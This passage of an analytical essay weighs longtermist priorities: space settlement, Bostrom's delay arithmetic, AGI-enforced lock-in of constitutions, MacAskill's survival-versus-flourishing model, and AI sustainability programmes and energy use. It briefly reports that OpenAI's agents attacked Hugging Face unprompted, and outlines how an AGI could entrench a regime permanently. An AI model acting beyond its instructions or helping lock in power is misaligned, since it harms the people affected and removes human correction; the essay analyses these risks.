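Preserving knowledge meets both conditions in part. If 2 per cent of an archive's tapes become unreadable each year, about a third are lost in twenty years, and nobody can record a language after its last speaker dies. However, only the recording and copying are urgent. Later AI systems will probably transcribe and translate the material better and more cheaply, so a funder could pay for copies now and leave most of the analysis for later. An AI tool would qualify if it let a few linguists record many more languages while they are still spoken. An archive meant to help survivors rebuild after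 a collapse also has to exist before the collapse, although many ordinary libraries might survive too.

A constitution can shape a country for centuries. Waiting to design a better one is risky if somebody else may set the rules first, and powerful AI could make those rules much harder to change.

### Leaving the Earth

Life on Earth can last only roughly another billion years, and the case for settling space starts from this limit. Owe and Baum point out that other species will also die out with the planet unless a technological civilisation takes them into space.

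Survival requires only a minimal settlement some time in that billion years. Waiting 10,000 years to start would use up a hundred-thousandth of the available time. Owe and Baum think civilisation is already in a position to build such a settlement eventually, as long as it stays intact. The fate of the Earth is therefore almost no reason to fund AI for space settlement today.

Owe and Baum say that making the future as good as possible calls for settling space sooner and on a larger scale, to fill the universe with whatever is valuable. AI would be useful because machines that build and repair things on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, which take between three and twenty-two minutes to arrive by radio.

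80,000 Hours' *Space governance* gives another reason: a spacefaring humanity could survive a disaster confined to one planet. Thorstad's doubt that a Mars colony would help against a hostile AI system applies here too.

Much of the work may also happen without charitable money. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* describes a competition among the United States, China, newer spacefaring nations and companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin. These competitors have military and commercial reasons to pay for better space robots.

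### One percentage point against ten million years

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement, a loss that matters to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that 10^10 people could live around each. On these figures, each second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. With digital minds in place of biological people, he put the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

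These numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress, but Bostrom draws a different conclusion. Suppose a settled civilisation could last until *T* years from now, and the probability that humanity gets that far is *p*. Waiting *D* years to raise the probability by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *D*) > *pT*, or *D* < 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01).

Since a probability can't exceed 1, a delay of up to 0.01*T* is always worth accepting for one more percentage point of safety. Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, that point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which is Bostrom's figure. People who care about expansion should therefore prioritize reducing existential risk, because no delay they could realistically cause or prevent comes close to 10 million years.

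The result depends on how long a settled civilisation could last. The table also includes the much smaller 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk that Greaves and MacAskill suppose a billion dollars of AI safety work could achieve.

| How long the civilisation could last | Delay worth accepting for 1 percentage point | Delay worth accepting for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 10,000 years |
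| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 5 weeks |

If a billion years are at stake, a billion dollars of space research would have to bring settlement forward by 10,000 years to do as much good as the safety work, which is impossible if settlement would otherwise begin within a few centuries. If only 10,000 years are at stake, bringing it forward by five weeks would be enough, and space research might do more good. But expansion would then no longer offer the astronomical benefits that made it attractive.

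Bostrom gives a different answer for people with person-affecting views, who think extinction is bad mainly because people now living would each lose perhaps 40 years of life. He thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some of these people will live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, for example because researchers find a way to stop ageing. Speed then matters more, since anyone who dies of old age before then will miss it. This is a better argument for research on ageing than for research on space, because a person who stopped ageing could wait for space to be settled.

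If civilisation survives, later generations will have better tools. Suppose designing a self-sufficient settlement would cost a billion dollars today, and AI halves the cost every ten years. In fifty years the same design would cost about 31 million dollars, and the money saved could go towards making those fifty years safer.

Settlement may become possible much sooner than this suggests. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. According to the paper, such launches could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. But AI that capable could also design the spacecraft, so research on settlement today would save very little time.

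### Choices that may become permanent

Waiting is a mistake if an early choice rules out the alternatives, a situation that writers on the long-term future call lock-in. In a definition that Forethought takes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome changes from notably uncertain to much more predictable. A locked-in feature can still vary over time, so a permanent cycle of booms and crashes could be locked in.

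Laws and regimes have usually changed in the end because leaders die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new inventions overtake them. Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, might remove these causes of change. A dominant government could make its constitution permanent in four steps:

1. It would train an AGI to have the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
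2. It would give the AGI power over the police and the armed forces, which might themselves consist of robots.
3. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all.
4. It would reload the original copy from time to time, to check that later versions still had the same goal.

The government wouldn't need all of this at once. A regime able to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Twenty stages, each twice as long as the one before, would last over 10 million years. With a 90 per cent chance of completing each stage, the regime's chance of completing all twenty would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. At 50 per cent a stage, it would be about one in a million. The danger is therefore serious only if holding power makes it easier to keep, as Forethought expects.

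The plan also requires developers to give an AI system a goal and be certain that the system will keep it. They aren't close to this, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. One Forethought author nevertheless expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate assumes that AGI is likely to arrive within our lifetimes.

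If the judgement is even roughly right, some work for the distant future can't wait, such as research on the values that developers build into powerful AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends giving AI systems a moral character of their own as well as making them obedient. An AI adviser with good values might push back if a president asked for something cruel. If people lost control of an AI that cared about them to some degree, it might at least leave them the Earth. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, add that AI systems which follow only human interests may neglect animals and ecosystems, but admit that the alternatives may be hard to implement.

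Early rules for space could matter for a similar reason. If star systems turn out to be easier to defend than to attack, whoever first owns them may keep them for good. A "finders keepers" rule would give them to whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would give them to whoever was richest. Even within the solar system, the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured a good share of it could outgrow all its rivals without a war. Forethought suggests delaying large-scale settlement and adding a clause to new space laws making any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A lawyer could draft that clause now at little cost and without any AI research.

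Forethought also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them, perhaps every twenty years. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution naturally expired after nineteen years. The countries that founded Intelsat, a global satellite network, began with an interim agreement in the 1960s, and it helped that the members other than the United States weren't committing themselves permanently. They began negotiating a permanent agreement five years later, and it took effect four years after that.

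This advice conflicts with the idea of designing institutions to last. AI that could protect a good constitution for a million years could protect a bad one just as well, so research on permanent enforcement could help a dictator. Research on how to revise an AI system's values safely, or on how to make AI-enforced agreements expire, carries less of this risk. Forethought concedes that it hasn't examined its proposals deeply and that many may be mistaken or harmful.

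### Surviving and flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes surviving, or avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes, from flourishing, or making the future better if humanity survives. Let *S* be the probability of survival and *F* the value of the future after survival, as a share of the best future humanity could achieve. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *F*.

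MacAskill illustrates this with *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, values close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.08 in expectation. Removing all the risk to survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

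Nobody can solve either problem completely, so a funder needs to compare small improvements. On MacAskill's figures, an extra percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and an extra percentage point of flourishing adds 0.008. Research on flourishing is therefore the better choice unless a dollar spent on survival research gains more than eight times as many percentage points, which it might well do. Researchers have some idea how to make a pandemic less likely, but they can't measure whether a change in an AI system's values has improved the far future by a percentage point or made it worse. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two aims are of roughly similar priority.

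The 10 per cent figure is also a moral judgement. He argues that even a world that seems wonderful to us might fall far short of the best possible one. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would already have most of the possible value might set *F* at 0.9. Removing the risk to survival would then add 0.18, while perfecting the future would add only 0.08, so survival would be the larger problem.

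Forethought makes a more speculative argument against prioritising survival. If humans died out, it thinks another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain, and it gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50 per cent, there would be only a 25 per cent chance that our region stayed empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less, provided the replacements were as good as we are. Greaves and MacAskill treated extinction as permanent because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again, though some other species could still take its place. But the evidence on aliens and future species is far too weak to justify cutting a pandemic budget, and a replacement civilisation would not benefit people alive today.

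The two aims also overlap. MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what an ideal future would look like, so he doesn't want to choose one now. He recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a society with very low existential risk that keeps its options open, lets many moral views flourish and makes major decisions carefully. Safety research would help bring about such a society.

### The case against expansion

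The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would endanger humanity. In *Dark skies* (2020) he predicts that separate worlds with no common government would be prone to total war. Any civilisation able to move asteroids for mining could also drop them on a planet, which could be millions of times as destructive as all nuclear weapons combined. According to Milligan, Deudney also worries that weapons in space make nuclear war on Earth more likely, that running large space projects would encourage an authoritarian world state, and that a colony on Mars would eventually turn against the Earth. Deudney calls ambitious expansion "deeply undesirable for humanity and the Earth for at least several centuries".

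Milligan replies that redirecting an asteroid towards the Earth is difficult, and that people on Earth could use the same technology to push it away. The danger might be temporary. He also doubts that anyone can predict so confidently where expansion leads, or that governments have a workable way to give it up. A reviewer in The New Atlantis finds each of Deudney's arguments strong but thinks that together they would make nearly any action unacceptable.

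Deudney and Forethought disagree about how easy it would be to defend territory in space. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, Deudney expects space to be "extremely offense dominant", meaning that attack is much easier than defence. In that case, the first owners of a territory might soon lose it, so early property rules would matter less than Forethought thinks, but war would be more likely. Both could be right at different distances. An attack on Mars from Earth takes months. Even at nearly the speed of light, an attack on another star would take years, which the defenders could use to build.

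Bostrom's calculation supports Deudney's advice to wait, even for people who want to fill the universe. If a billion years are at stake, a 500-year delay loses one two-millionth of the total, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 2 million. But the delay could become permanent. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Phil Torres, warns that people may take such scepticism too seriously and prevent expansion altogether. If a 500-year pause had a 1 per cent chance of never ending, the expected loss from that chance would equal the loss from a 10-million-year delay.

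Expansion could also spread suffering. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects it to cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with wild animals, most of which could face hunger, disease and predators, or they might run simulated worlds whose inhabitants can feel pain. Someone who thinks happy lives can compensate for miserable ones may still favour expansion, and nobody knows whether simulated animals would feel anything. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* correctly points out that preventing extinction often does little to make the future better. Tomasik doesn't want to oppose other people's hopes of space travel, but he recommends working to ensure that an intergalactic future is good if it happens, rather than trying to bring it about.

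Advocates of expansion also disagree about what should expand. Owe and Baum note that a person who values only humans would want to spread human populations, while someone who values ecosystems or conscious machines would want to spread those instead. Owe and Baum themselves disagree about which non-human things have value in themselves. A company that launched the first self-copying probes would be making this choice for everyone.

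## AI and sustainability programmes

Governments, companies and universities already run many AI projects in the name of sustainability, and the usual definition of sustainability mentions future generations. How much these projects serve the long-term future depends on what the people behind each one want to sustain and why, for how long, and with how much effort. Owe and Baum ask people to state these choices explicitly because the word "sustainability" does not specify them. The word does not even settle whether something should be sustained, since nobody thinks it is wrong for sprinters to run at an unsustainable speed.

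The moral sense of "sustainability" comes mainly from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. It did not specify how many generations count, or what to do when their needs conflict with those of people alive today.

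What to sustain depends on the reason for sustaining it. Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps bring about something else that is good. A plantation could replace a forest for someone who values only the timber, but not for someone who values the forest itself.

The time scale matters just as much. If farmers pump water from an aquifer that rain does not refill, and the supply will last 200 years, they provide for about eight generations but leave no water for people a thousand years from now. Deciding how much effort to put into sustainability also means deciding what to give up for it. Owe and Baum point out that basic research often helps later generations at the expense of people today, who would gain more from spending on applied research.

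Owe and Baum also reject the popular division of sustainability into social, economic and environmental "pillars". Many kinds of air pollution disperse so quickly that they hardly affect later generations, so a project that cleans a city's air can be well worth funding without being a sustainability project in this stricter sense. Fairness among people now alive may matter for other reasons, but Owe and Baum think education and investment often do more to help later generations support themselves.

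### Sustaining and optimising

Sustaining something means keeping it going in at least a minimal form, while optimising long-term value means making the future as good as it can be. A society could satisfy the Brundtland definition by living at subsistence level forever. Owe and Baum think that would waste an enormous opportunity, so they treat sustainability as a minimum standard and optimisation as the better goal. The table compares three invented futures, with a minimum standard of one unit of value in each of the next 1,000 centuries.

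| Future | Value per century | Centuries | Total value | Meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting subsistence | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Plenty, then collapse | 5 | 300 | 1,500 | No |
| Lasting plenty | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Yes |

Someone who cares only about sustainability would choose lasting subsistence over plenty followed by collapse, while someone who adds up value would choose the plenty, because 300 rich centuries contain more value than 1,000 poor ones. People who dislike that second result can first rule out futures that don't meet the minimum, then choose the best of the rest.

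Sustainability and optimisation mostly support the same present decisions, since both require people to keep civilisation running through pandemics, wars and global warming. They differ on technology that makes life better without making it more secure. People don't need self-driving cars or AI search engines to survive, so developing them has little to do with sustainability in Owe and Baum's sense, but it could count as optimisation if the improvement lasted. Almost any company can claim that its product improves the future, so the optimisation label is easy to abuse.

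### Counting animals and ecosystems

Under most definitions of sustainability, only humans matter for their own sake. Owe and Baum consider this a moral error. They argue that humans are animals, and that other animals also feel pleasure and pain and strive to stay alive, so these capacities can't justify valuing humans alone. They accept that a human life may count for more than a spider's, since it can be longer and richer.

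This is a strong argument for giving moral weight to animals that can feel, but it doesn't apply to ecosystems, which can't. People who value ecosystems for their own sake usually appeal instead to the way living and non-living things depend on one another. When conservationists poison rats on an island to save its seabirds, they protect an ecosystem by killing animals that can suffer. An AI camera that finds the rats is therefore good if ecosystems matter for their own sake, but doubtful if moral weight depends on the capacity to feel.

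Much environmental work, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, helps both people and other species, so a programme has reason to do it even if it values only humans. But some species could die out with almost no effect on human welfare, and such a programme would have little reason to save them.

Baum and Owe apply the same concern to AI ethics. Researchers have written much more about which person a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash than about whether such cars will draw people away from trains and bicycles. Researchers also study whether AI systems treat some groups of people unfairly, but Baum and Owe knew of no work on bias against nonhumans, which AI could pick up from the language in its training data.

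More recent work has moved somewhat closer to their position. *Position* (2026) proposes "planet-centered" AI, with moral concern for ecosystems, nonhuman life and future generations. However, it describes them as "conditions for human flourishing", which is an instrumental reason to care about them. Planet-centred AI of this kind might not protect a wetland that people could flourish without.

Counting harm to nonhumans also changes which catastrophes look worst. A pathogen that killed every human and nothing else might leave many wild species better off for hundreds of millions of years, though they would eventually die with the Earth. An AI system that transformed the planet without regard for life would destroy humans and nonhumans together. Someone who values ecosystems therefore has a stronger reason to support AI safety than work against a disease that affects only people.

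### The 2021 survey and later counts

Owe and Baum examined ethics principles and research publications to find out how people who work on AI used the term "sustainability". They took the principles from *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets. Jobin and colleagues had found it particularly problematic that so few sets mentioned sustainability, given how much energy AI uses. Owe and Baum found the subject in 11 of the 84.

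For the publications, they searched Google Scholar in September 2021 for "sustainability" together with either "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and took the first ten pages of results from each search. This produced 153 different publications. They couldn't obtain 11 and judged 60 others irrelevant, which left 82. In most cases they read the abstract and introduction and skimmed the rest.

| | Sets of principles (11) | Publications (82) |
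|---|---|---|
| Concern environmental sustainability | 7 | 66 |
| Concern the survival of the AI system itself | 3 | 7 |
| Concern something else | 1 | 9 |
| Value only humans for their own sake | 3 | 56 |
| Value humans and nonhumans | 5 | 10 |
| Are unclear about what has value | 5 | 16 |
| Refer to future generations | 2 | 7 |
| Give another time scale | 0 | 1 |
| Give no time scale | 9 | 74 |
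| State how much effort to make | 0 | 0 |

(The three counts of value for the principles add up to 13, although there are only 11 sets, so they must overlap or contain a mistake.)

The survey shows how loosely people used the term. One publication on company performance wrote of sustainable growth, sustainable investment and "sustainable competitive advantages" without defining any of them. The lack of a time scale in 74 publications does not show that they all ignored the future. Twenty-nine of the 82 cited the Brundtland definition or the United Nations goals that grew out of it, and at most seven of these referred to future generations. Some of the others may have taken concern for later generations for granted. The order of Google's results also influenced which publications Owe and Baum saw.

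No later count covers all the questions that Owe and Baum examined. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* found sustainability in 22 per cent of 200 sets of guidelines, compared with 13 per cent in the collection they used. The larger sample covers much the same period, 2014 to 2022, so the higher figure doesn't show that interest has grown.

In a much larger review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) examined 1,291 studies from the period up to the end of 2024. Of the 523 studies that concerned the environment, 72 per cent addressed energy use and carbon dioxide, and fewer than 5 per cent addressed water. They classified studies by type of impact, method, scale and outlook, but not by time horizon or by what has intrinsic value. They included existential risk as one of AI's possible effects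 on human well-being, and found that 86 per cent of the studies on it were conceptual, with little data.

### What current programmes do

Much current work takes its aims from the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals with 169 targets that United Nations members adopted in 2015 and hoped to reach by 2030. In 2020 Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues judged that AI could help with 134 of the targets and hinder 59. For the goals on climate, oceans and life on land, they thought AI could help with 93 per cent of the targets, a figure that Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) still cite in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*. These counts measure how widely people might apply AI, but not how much good it would do, because a slightly better map of a forest counts as much as a way to stop its destruction.

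The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, built its AI for Good programme around the same goals and brings governments, companies and researchers together at a regular summit. Climate Change AI, a network of researchers, grew out of a 2019 paper that catalogued ways to use machine learning against climate change. Baum and Owe cite practical projects from Microsoft's AI for Earth programme, including image analysis to monitor endangered species, mosquito control that limits both dengue fever and environmental damage, and better ways of clearing plastic from the oceans.

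Some governments have their own programmes. Spain's 2024 AI strategy promotes the use of AI in renewable energy, water management, farming and biodiversity protection. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), Spain also has a National Plan for Green Algorithms, which funds research, two university chairs and tools that help developers measure and reduce their energy use.

*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) sets out a broader research agenda, which began with a workshop of more than 20 scientists in Stockholm. It covers eight areas, including fresh water, oceans, cities and "interconnected shocks", such as a drought that contributes to a war. The paper discusses AI's environmental harms and biases at some length, but concludes that responsible uses of AI in sustainability research are "an urgent necessity". Google DeepMind, which has an obvious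 interest in that conclusion because it develops AI, paid for the workshop and research assistance and employs two of the contributors.

They also reviewed 8,504 papers from 2020 to 2024, using AI to help select and sort them, and identified the methods used in 5,603. About 42 per cent of these used classical machine learning, statistical methods that run on ordinary processors. Another 39 per cent used neural networks trained for a particular task, and 19 per cent used newer methods such as large language models. Most AI for sustainability in those years therefore had little in common with the general-purpose systems that worry AI safety researchers.

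### Two programmes compared

Owe and Baum's questions reveal how much two of these programmes leave undecided.

| Question | AI for the Sustainable Development Goals | *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* |
|---|---|---|
| What should people sustain? | Human development and the environment it needs | A stable climate, resilient ecosystems and the societies that depend on them |
| Why? | Mainly for the sake of people | Mainly for human health and prosperity |
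| For how long? | Targets for 2030, with a general concern for future generations | "Present and future generations", without a number |
| With how much effort? | No stated share of AI research | Urgently, but with no stated share |

Suppose a funder must choose between an AI irrigation tool that helps farmers waste less water and a model of what would happen if several grain-exporting regions lost their harvests in the same year. Under the United Nations goals, the irrigation tool would take priority, since it could bring measurable progress on water and hunger within a few years. Galaz and colleagues' work on fresh water and on shocks covers both kinds of project, but it includes no rule for choosing between them.

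Someone who gives priority to catastrophes would estimate how many deaths each project might prevent. If a worldwide harvest failure would kill 100 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. An AI model of such failures that led governments to prepare well enough to prevent 1 per cent of those deaths would save 1,000 lives a year in expectation. An irrigation tool that saved 500 a year would then be the worse investment, even for a funder with no interest in distant generations. But if ministers ignored the model and it prevented only 0.1 per cent of the deaths, the irrigation tool would save five times as many lives.

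### Extreme climates, food and disease

The two movements agree most about disasters that could spread worldwide. Galaz and colleagues report that many kinds of shock, such as floods, conflicts and disease outbreaks, have become more likely to hit the same country in the same year, with most of the increase between 1970 and 2000. Most risk management methods still deal with one hazard in one sector at a time.

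Treating risks as unrelated can badly understate the danger. If two farming regions each have a 10 per cent yearly chance of a failed harvest and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in 1 per cent of years. If a failure in one raises the chance in the other to 30 per cent, because the same weather pattern affects both or because one depends on the other's fertiliser, both will fail in 3 per cent of years. A government that stored grain on the assumption that the failures were unrelated would run short three times as often as it expected.

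AI already helps with parts of this problem. Researchers have used it to predict how a sudden loss of farming supplies, such as a ban on fertiliser exports, would affect harvests. The results were good overall but differed widely between crops and climates. Others have used AI to model the spread of disease, which complements the tools for detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines described earlier. The Violence & Impacts Early Warning System forecasts political violence up to three years ahead.

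However, developers often train AI models in a way that makes them worst at the events that matter most here. Galaz and colleagues note that models can predict averages well and still miss extremes, because training doesn't specifically penalise them for missing rare events. Suppose that in 98 years out of 100 a region loses 2 per cent of its harvest, and in the other two years it loses 40 per cent. A model that always predicts 2 per cent has an average error of

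(2 × 38) / 100 = 0.76 percentage points.

Another model predicts both disasters exactly but is wrong by one point in every ordinary year. Its average error is 0.98 points, so by this usual measure it ranks below the useless model. A funder concerned with catastrophe could help at low cost by paying for tests that score models on the worst years.

AI climate models have a related difficulty, because nobody has observations of a much hotter Earth for them to learn from. Over shorter periods, AI weather forecasts now match the accuracy of traditional ones with much less computing, and some AI methods can predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, up to two years in advance. Galaz and colleagues report that present AI weather models perform surprisingly well in warmer conditions but tend to predict temperatures that are too low. They see more promise for long-term projections in hybrid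 models such as NeuralGCM, which calculates the movement of air from known physics and uses machine learning for processes too small or complex to calculate directly.

Hybrid models could also help researchers study tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. The Amazon rainforest, the polar ice sheets and the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards are among the systems that may have them. Tipping points suit a programme on catastrophe because knowing slightly more about an abrupt change could affect decisions worth trillions of dollars.

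Data are scarce in many of the places that would suffer most. In the papers that Galaz and colleagues reviewed, the United States appeared 2,548 times and Niger not at all, although Niger's population may grow from 26 million to 56 million by 2054. How much harm a hazard does also depends heavily on how poor people are and whether their government can respond, so a better flood model won't make up for missing data about the people living in the flood zone.

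People rarely use AI openly to make decisions about connected shocks. Leaders have to act quickly on incomplete information and make difficult moral choices, so they hesitate to trust a system they can't question. Galaz and colleagues think AI can still support these decisions, for example by guiding the first response to an outbreak before widespread testing is available.

### Where the priorities diverge

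Prioritising catastrophic risk would move money away from routine efficiency gains. Owe and Baum want people to judge environmental threats by their effect on the continuity of civilisation, not by the size of the disturbance to nature. Software that reduces heating in office buildings, for example, might save 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in total. Climate scientists estimate that a trillion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming, so the software would prevent about five millionths of a degree. It would also lower the owners' bills, which gives them a reason to buy it without help from a charity.

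Efficiency still matters when the scale is large enough. An AI system that helped chemists find a cheap way to make cement without emissions might prevent billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, and would reduce the chance of extreme warming far more than most studies of it could. Sustainability programmes would therefore move from small, profitable improvements to large or neglected ones, without giving up emissions cuts for disaster modelling.

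The share that should go to climate is more contentious. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. On these estimates, someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would give climate a modest share. Someone who worries about any disaster that kills hundreds of millions would give it more, since climate change could contribute to famine and war even if it didn't end civilisation.

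The aims conflict most directly over biodiversity. AI that identifies rare frogs from recordings may greatly help frogs without improving civilisation's chances of survival. Someone who values only humans could reasonably move its funding to pandemic prevention. Owe and Baum value nonhumans but also want to prioritise the distant future, so they have to choose between these aims. Protecting a species that would otherwise die out this decade has a lasting effect because extinction is permanent, but human extinction would prevent people from protecting any species.

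Openness is another source of conflict. Galaz and colleagues cite a proposal that developers of early-warning systems publish their training data and code, so that other scientists can check the results and poorer countries can use them. This suits flood forecasts much better than models of dangerous pathogens, and a programme against catastrophe would sometimes withhold its best tools from people who could put them to good use.

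### AI's own electricity use

Research on AI for sustainability is about what people can do with AI, while research on the sustainability of AI is about the environmental effects of building and running the systems. A flood-warning system can do good even if it runs on coal power. A wind-powered data centre still does environmental harm if its customers use it to find oil. Kunkel and colleagues call harmful uses "AI against sustainability" and think debates about AI and the environment overlook them.

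Electricity use is the best-studied environmental impact of AI. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite a projection that AI will use 200 to 400 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 1 per cent of the roughly 30,000 the world uses now. Kunkel and colleagues cite a projection that the energy use of AI data centres will more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030. If both projections are right, AI used less than 100 terawatt-hours in 2024.

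Generating 400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year would release 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or around half a per cent of current emissions from energy. This assumes about 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the present world average. That is a serious addition when emissions need to fall, but it is far from a global catastrophe. The burden can be much heavier locally. Companies often build data centres where water is short or electricity comes from especially dirty sources, and they compete with residents for water and electricity.

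These totals are uncertain because companies disclose little. An analysis cited by Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 84 per cent of leading language model use involved models with no environmental disclosure. Studies have also concentrated on training, although answering users' requests can cause several times the emissions of training, and in some cases ten times. Making the chips and buildings may account for 30 to 50 per cent of the total carbon footprint.

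Most environmental research uses smaller AI models than chatbots do, so the environmental impact of chatbots is a poor guide to that of the research. Some AI saves energy compared with the method it replaces. Galaz and colleagues describe an AI system that imitates an atmospheric model but runs almost a hundred times faster and uses less energy, although training such a system takes a lot of computing power. They advise researchers to use AI only where the likely benefits for sustainability outweigh the environmental harm.

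More efficient AI doesn't necessarily use less electricity in total. If a developer cuts the energy for each task by a share *s* and the number of tasks grows by a share *g*, total use changes by a factor of

(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*),

which is above 1 whenever *g* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). A 20 per cent saving disappears once people run 25 per cent more tasks, and a 50 per cent saving disappears once they run twice as many. Economists call this a rebound effect. It can occur in any industry where AI lowers costs, including driving, shipping and advertising.

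AI could also increase emissions from fossil fuels. According to an industry analysis cited by Kunkel and colleagues, AI and other digital technology can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 per cent. Cheaper production encourages companies to open fields that would otherwise lose money, and the extra emissions could exceed what many small efficiency projects save. Kunkel and colleagues also cite a study which found that in 2022 the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy.

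The research literature gives a more favourable impression. In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, 82 per cent of environmental studies were positive about AI, but this figure reflects researchers' choice of topics more than AI's effect on the environment. Fifty-eight per cent of the studies examined particular applications, many of them designed to help the environment, and 92 per cent of these studies were positive. Only 11 per cent examined wider effects such as rebound, and 53 per cent of these were positive. If the studies had been divided equally among applications, the environmental effects of computing, and wider effects, the positive share would have been about 71 per cent. The reviewers found no study that explicitly tested whether AI strengthens high-emission industries.

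Kunkel and colleagues want companies to report both their own emissions and those their customers cause by using AI. A similar rule could help with catastrophic risk, because in both cases most of the harm may come from the use of a system after the developer sells it. Kunkel and colleagues also mention work on existential and catastrophic risks as one source of experience in regulating harms before they occur.

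### Objections from sustainability scholars

Longtermists and sustainability scholars both appeal to future generations, but many sustainability scholars reject longtermists' conclusions, partly because of concerns about fairness within the present generation. According to *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI projects, the Brundtland definition requires a just distribution of resources among people now alive as well as between generations. Owe and Baum treat fairness among people now alive as a separate subject. A critic could say that they kept only the part of sustainability that suits longtermists and left out the requirement that rich countries share resources.

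They can answer that calling present injustice a separate problem doesn't make it unimportant, and that a clear definition helps people see when the two aims compete for the same money. That is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money, and Owe and Baum's belief that the distant future offers vastly larger opportunities favours spending on the future.

*Impact Matters!* also doubts that anyone can combine AI's benefits and burdens into a worldwide total. That doubt, if correct, would undermine longtermist calculations, which put deaths, delays and trillions of future lives on one scale. Longtermists can reply that every budget implies a comparison, since a government that spends a billion dollars on wetlands has decided against spending it on vaccines. But people can be forced to choose between options without knowing how they compare. A person can compare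 two projects for one river valley with some confidence and still have no idea how either compares with a small change in the chance of extinction.

*On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that people should start with a problem and ask what would solve it, rather than start with AI, which may play only a very small part in the answer. It warns that putting AI at the centre of sustainability will probably do more harm than good on the present path, and may distract people from the social changes that matter most. The article is about the environment, but the objection applies equally to using AI to prevent catastrophes. For example, a fund restricted to AI research could pay for famine forecasts but not for grain reserves, even if the reserves would prevent the famine. The objection has less force against AI safety research, because there AI is itself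 the source of the danger.

Scholars who study limits on natural resource use have another reason to be suspicious, because optimising the future can sound like a case for endless growth. Kunkel and colleagues warn that economic growth from AI may cancel out AI's efficiency gains. Owe and Baum favour expansion into space, but they want people to reflect on it first. The principle of equality across time does not require faster growth now, and a longtermist who thought growth was making civilisation more fragile would have a strong reason to slow it.

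Owe and Baum object to the usual idea of sustainability. A definition that refers to future generations without a limit includes people a hundred thousand years from now, yet most programmes plan for a few decades, and nobody has explained why later generations don't count. The best defence of the shorter horizon is that planners know roughly how to protect the fresh water, fertile soil and tolerable climate that people will need in 2100, whereas nobody knows what people will need in the year 100,000. But those people will need their ancestors to have survived, which is a reason for a sustainability programme to include preventing extinction even if it plans for nothing else beyond this century.

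## The case for present-day benefits and harms

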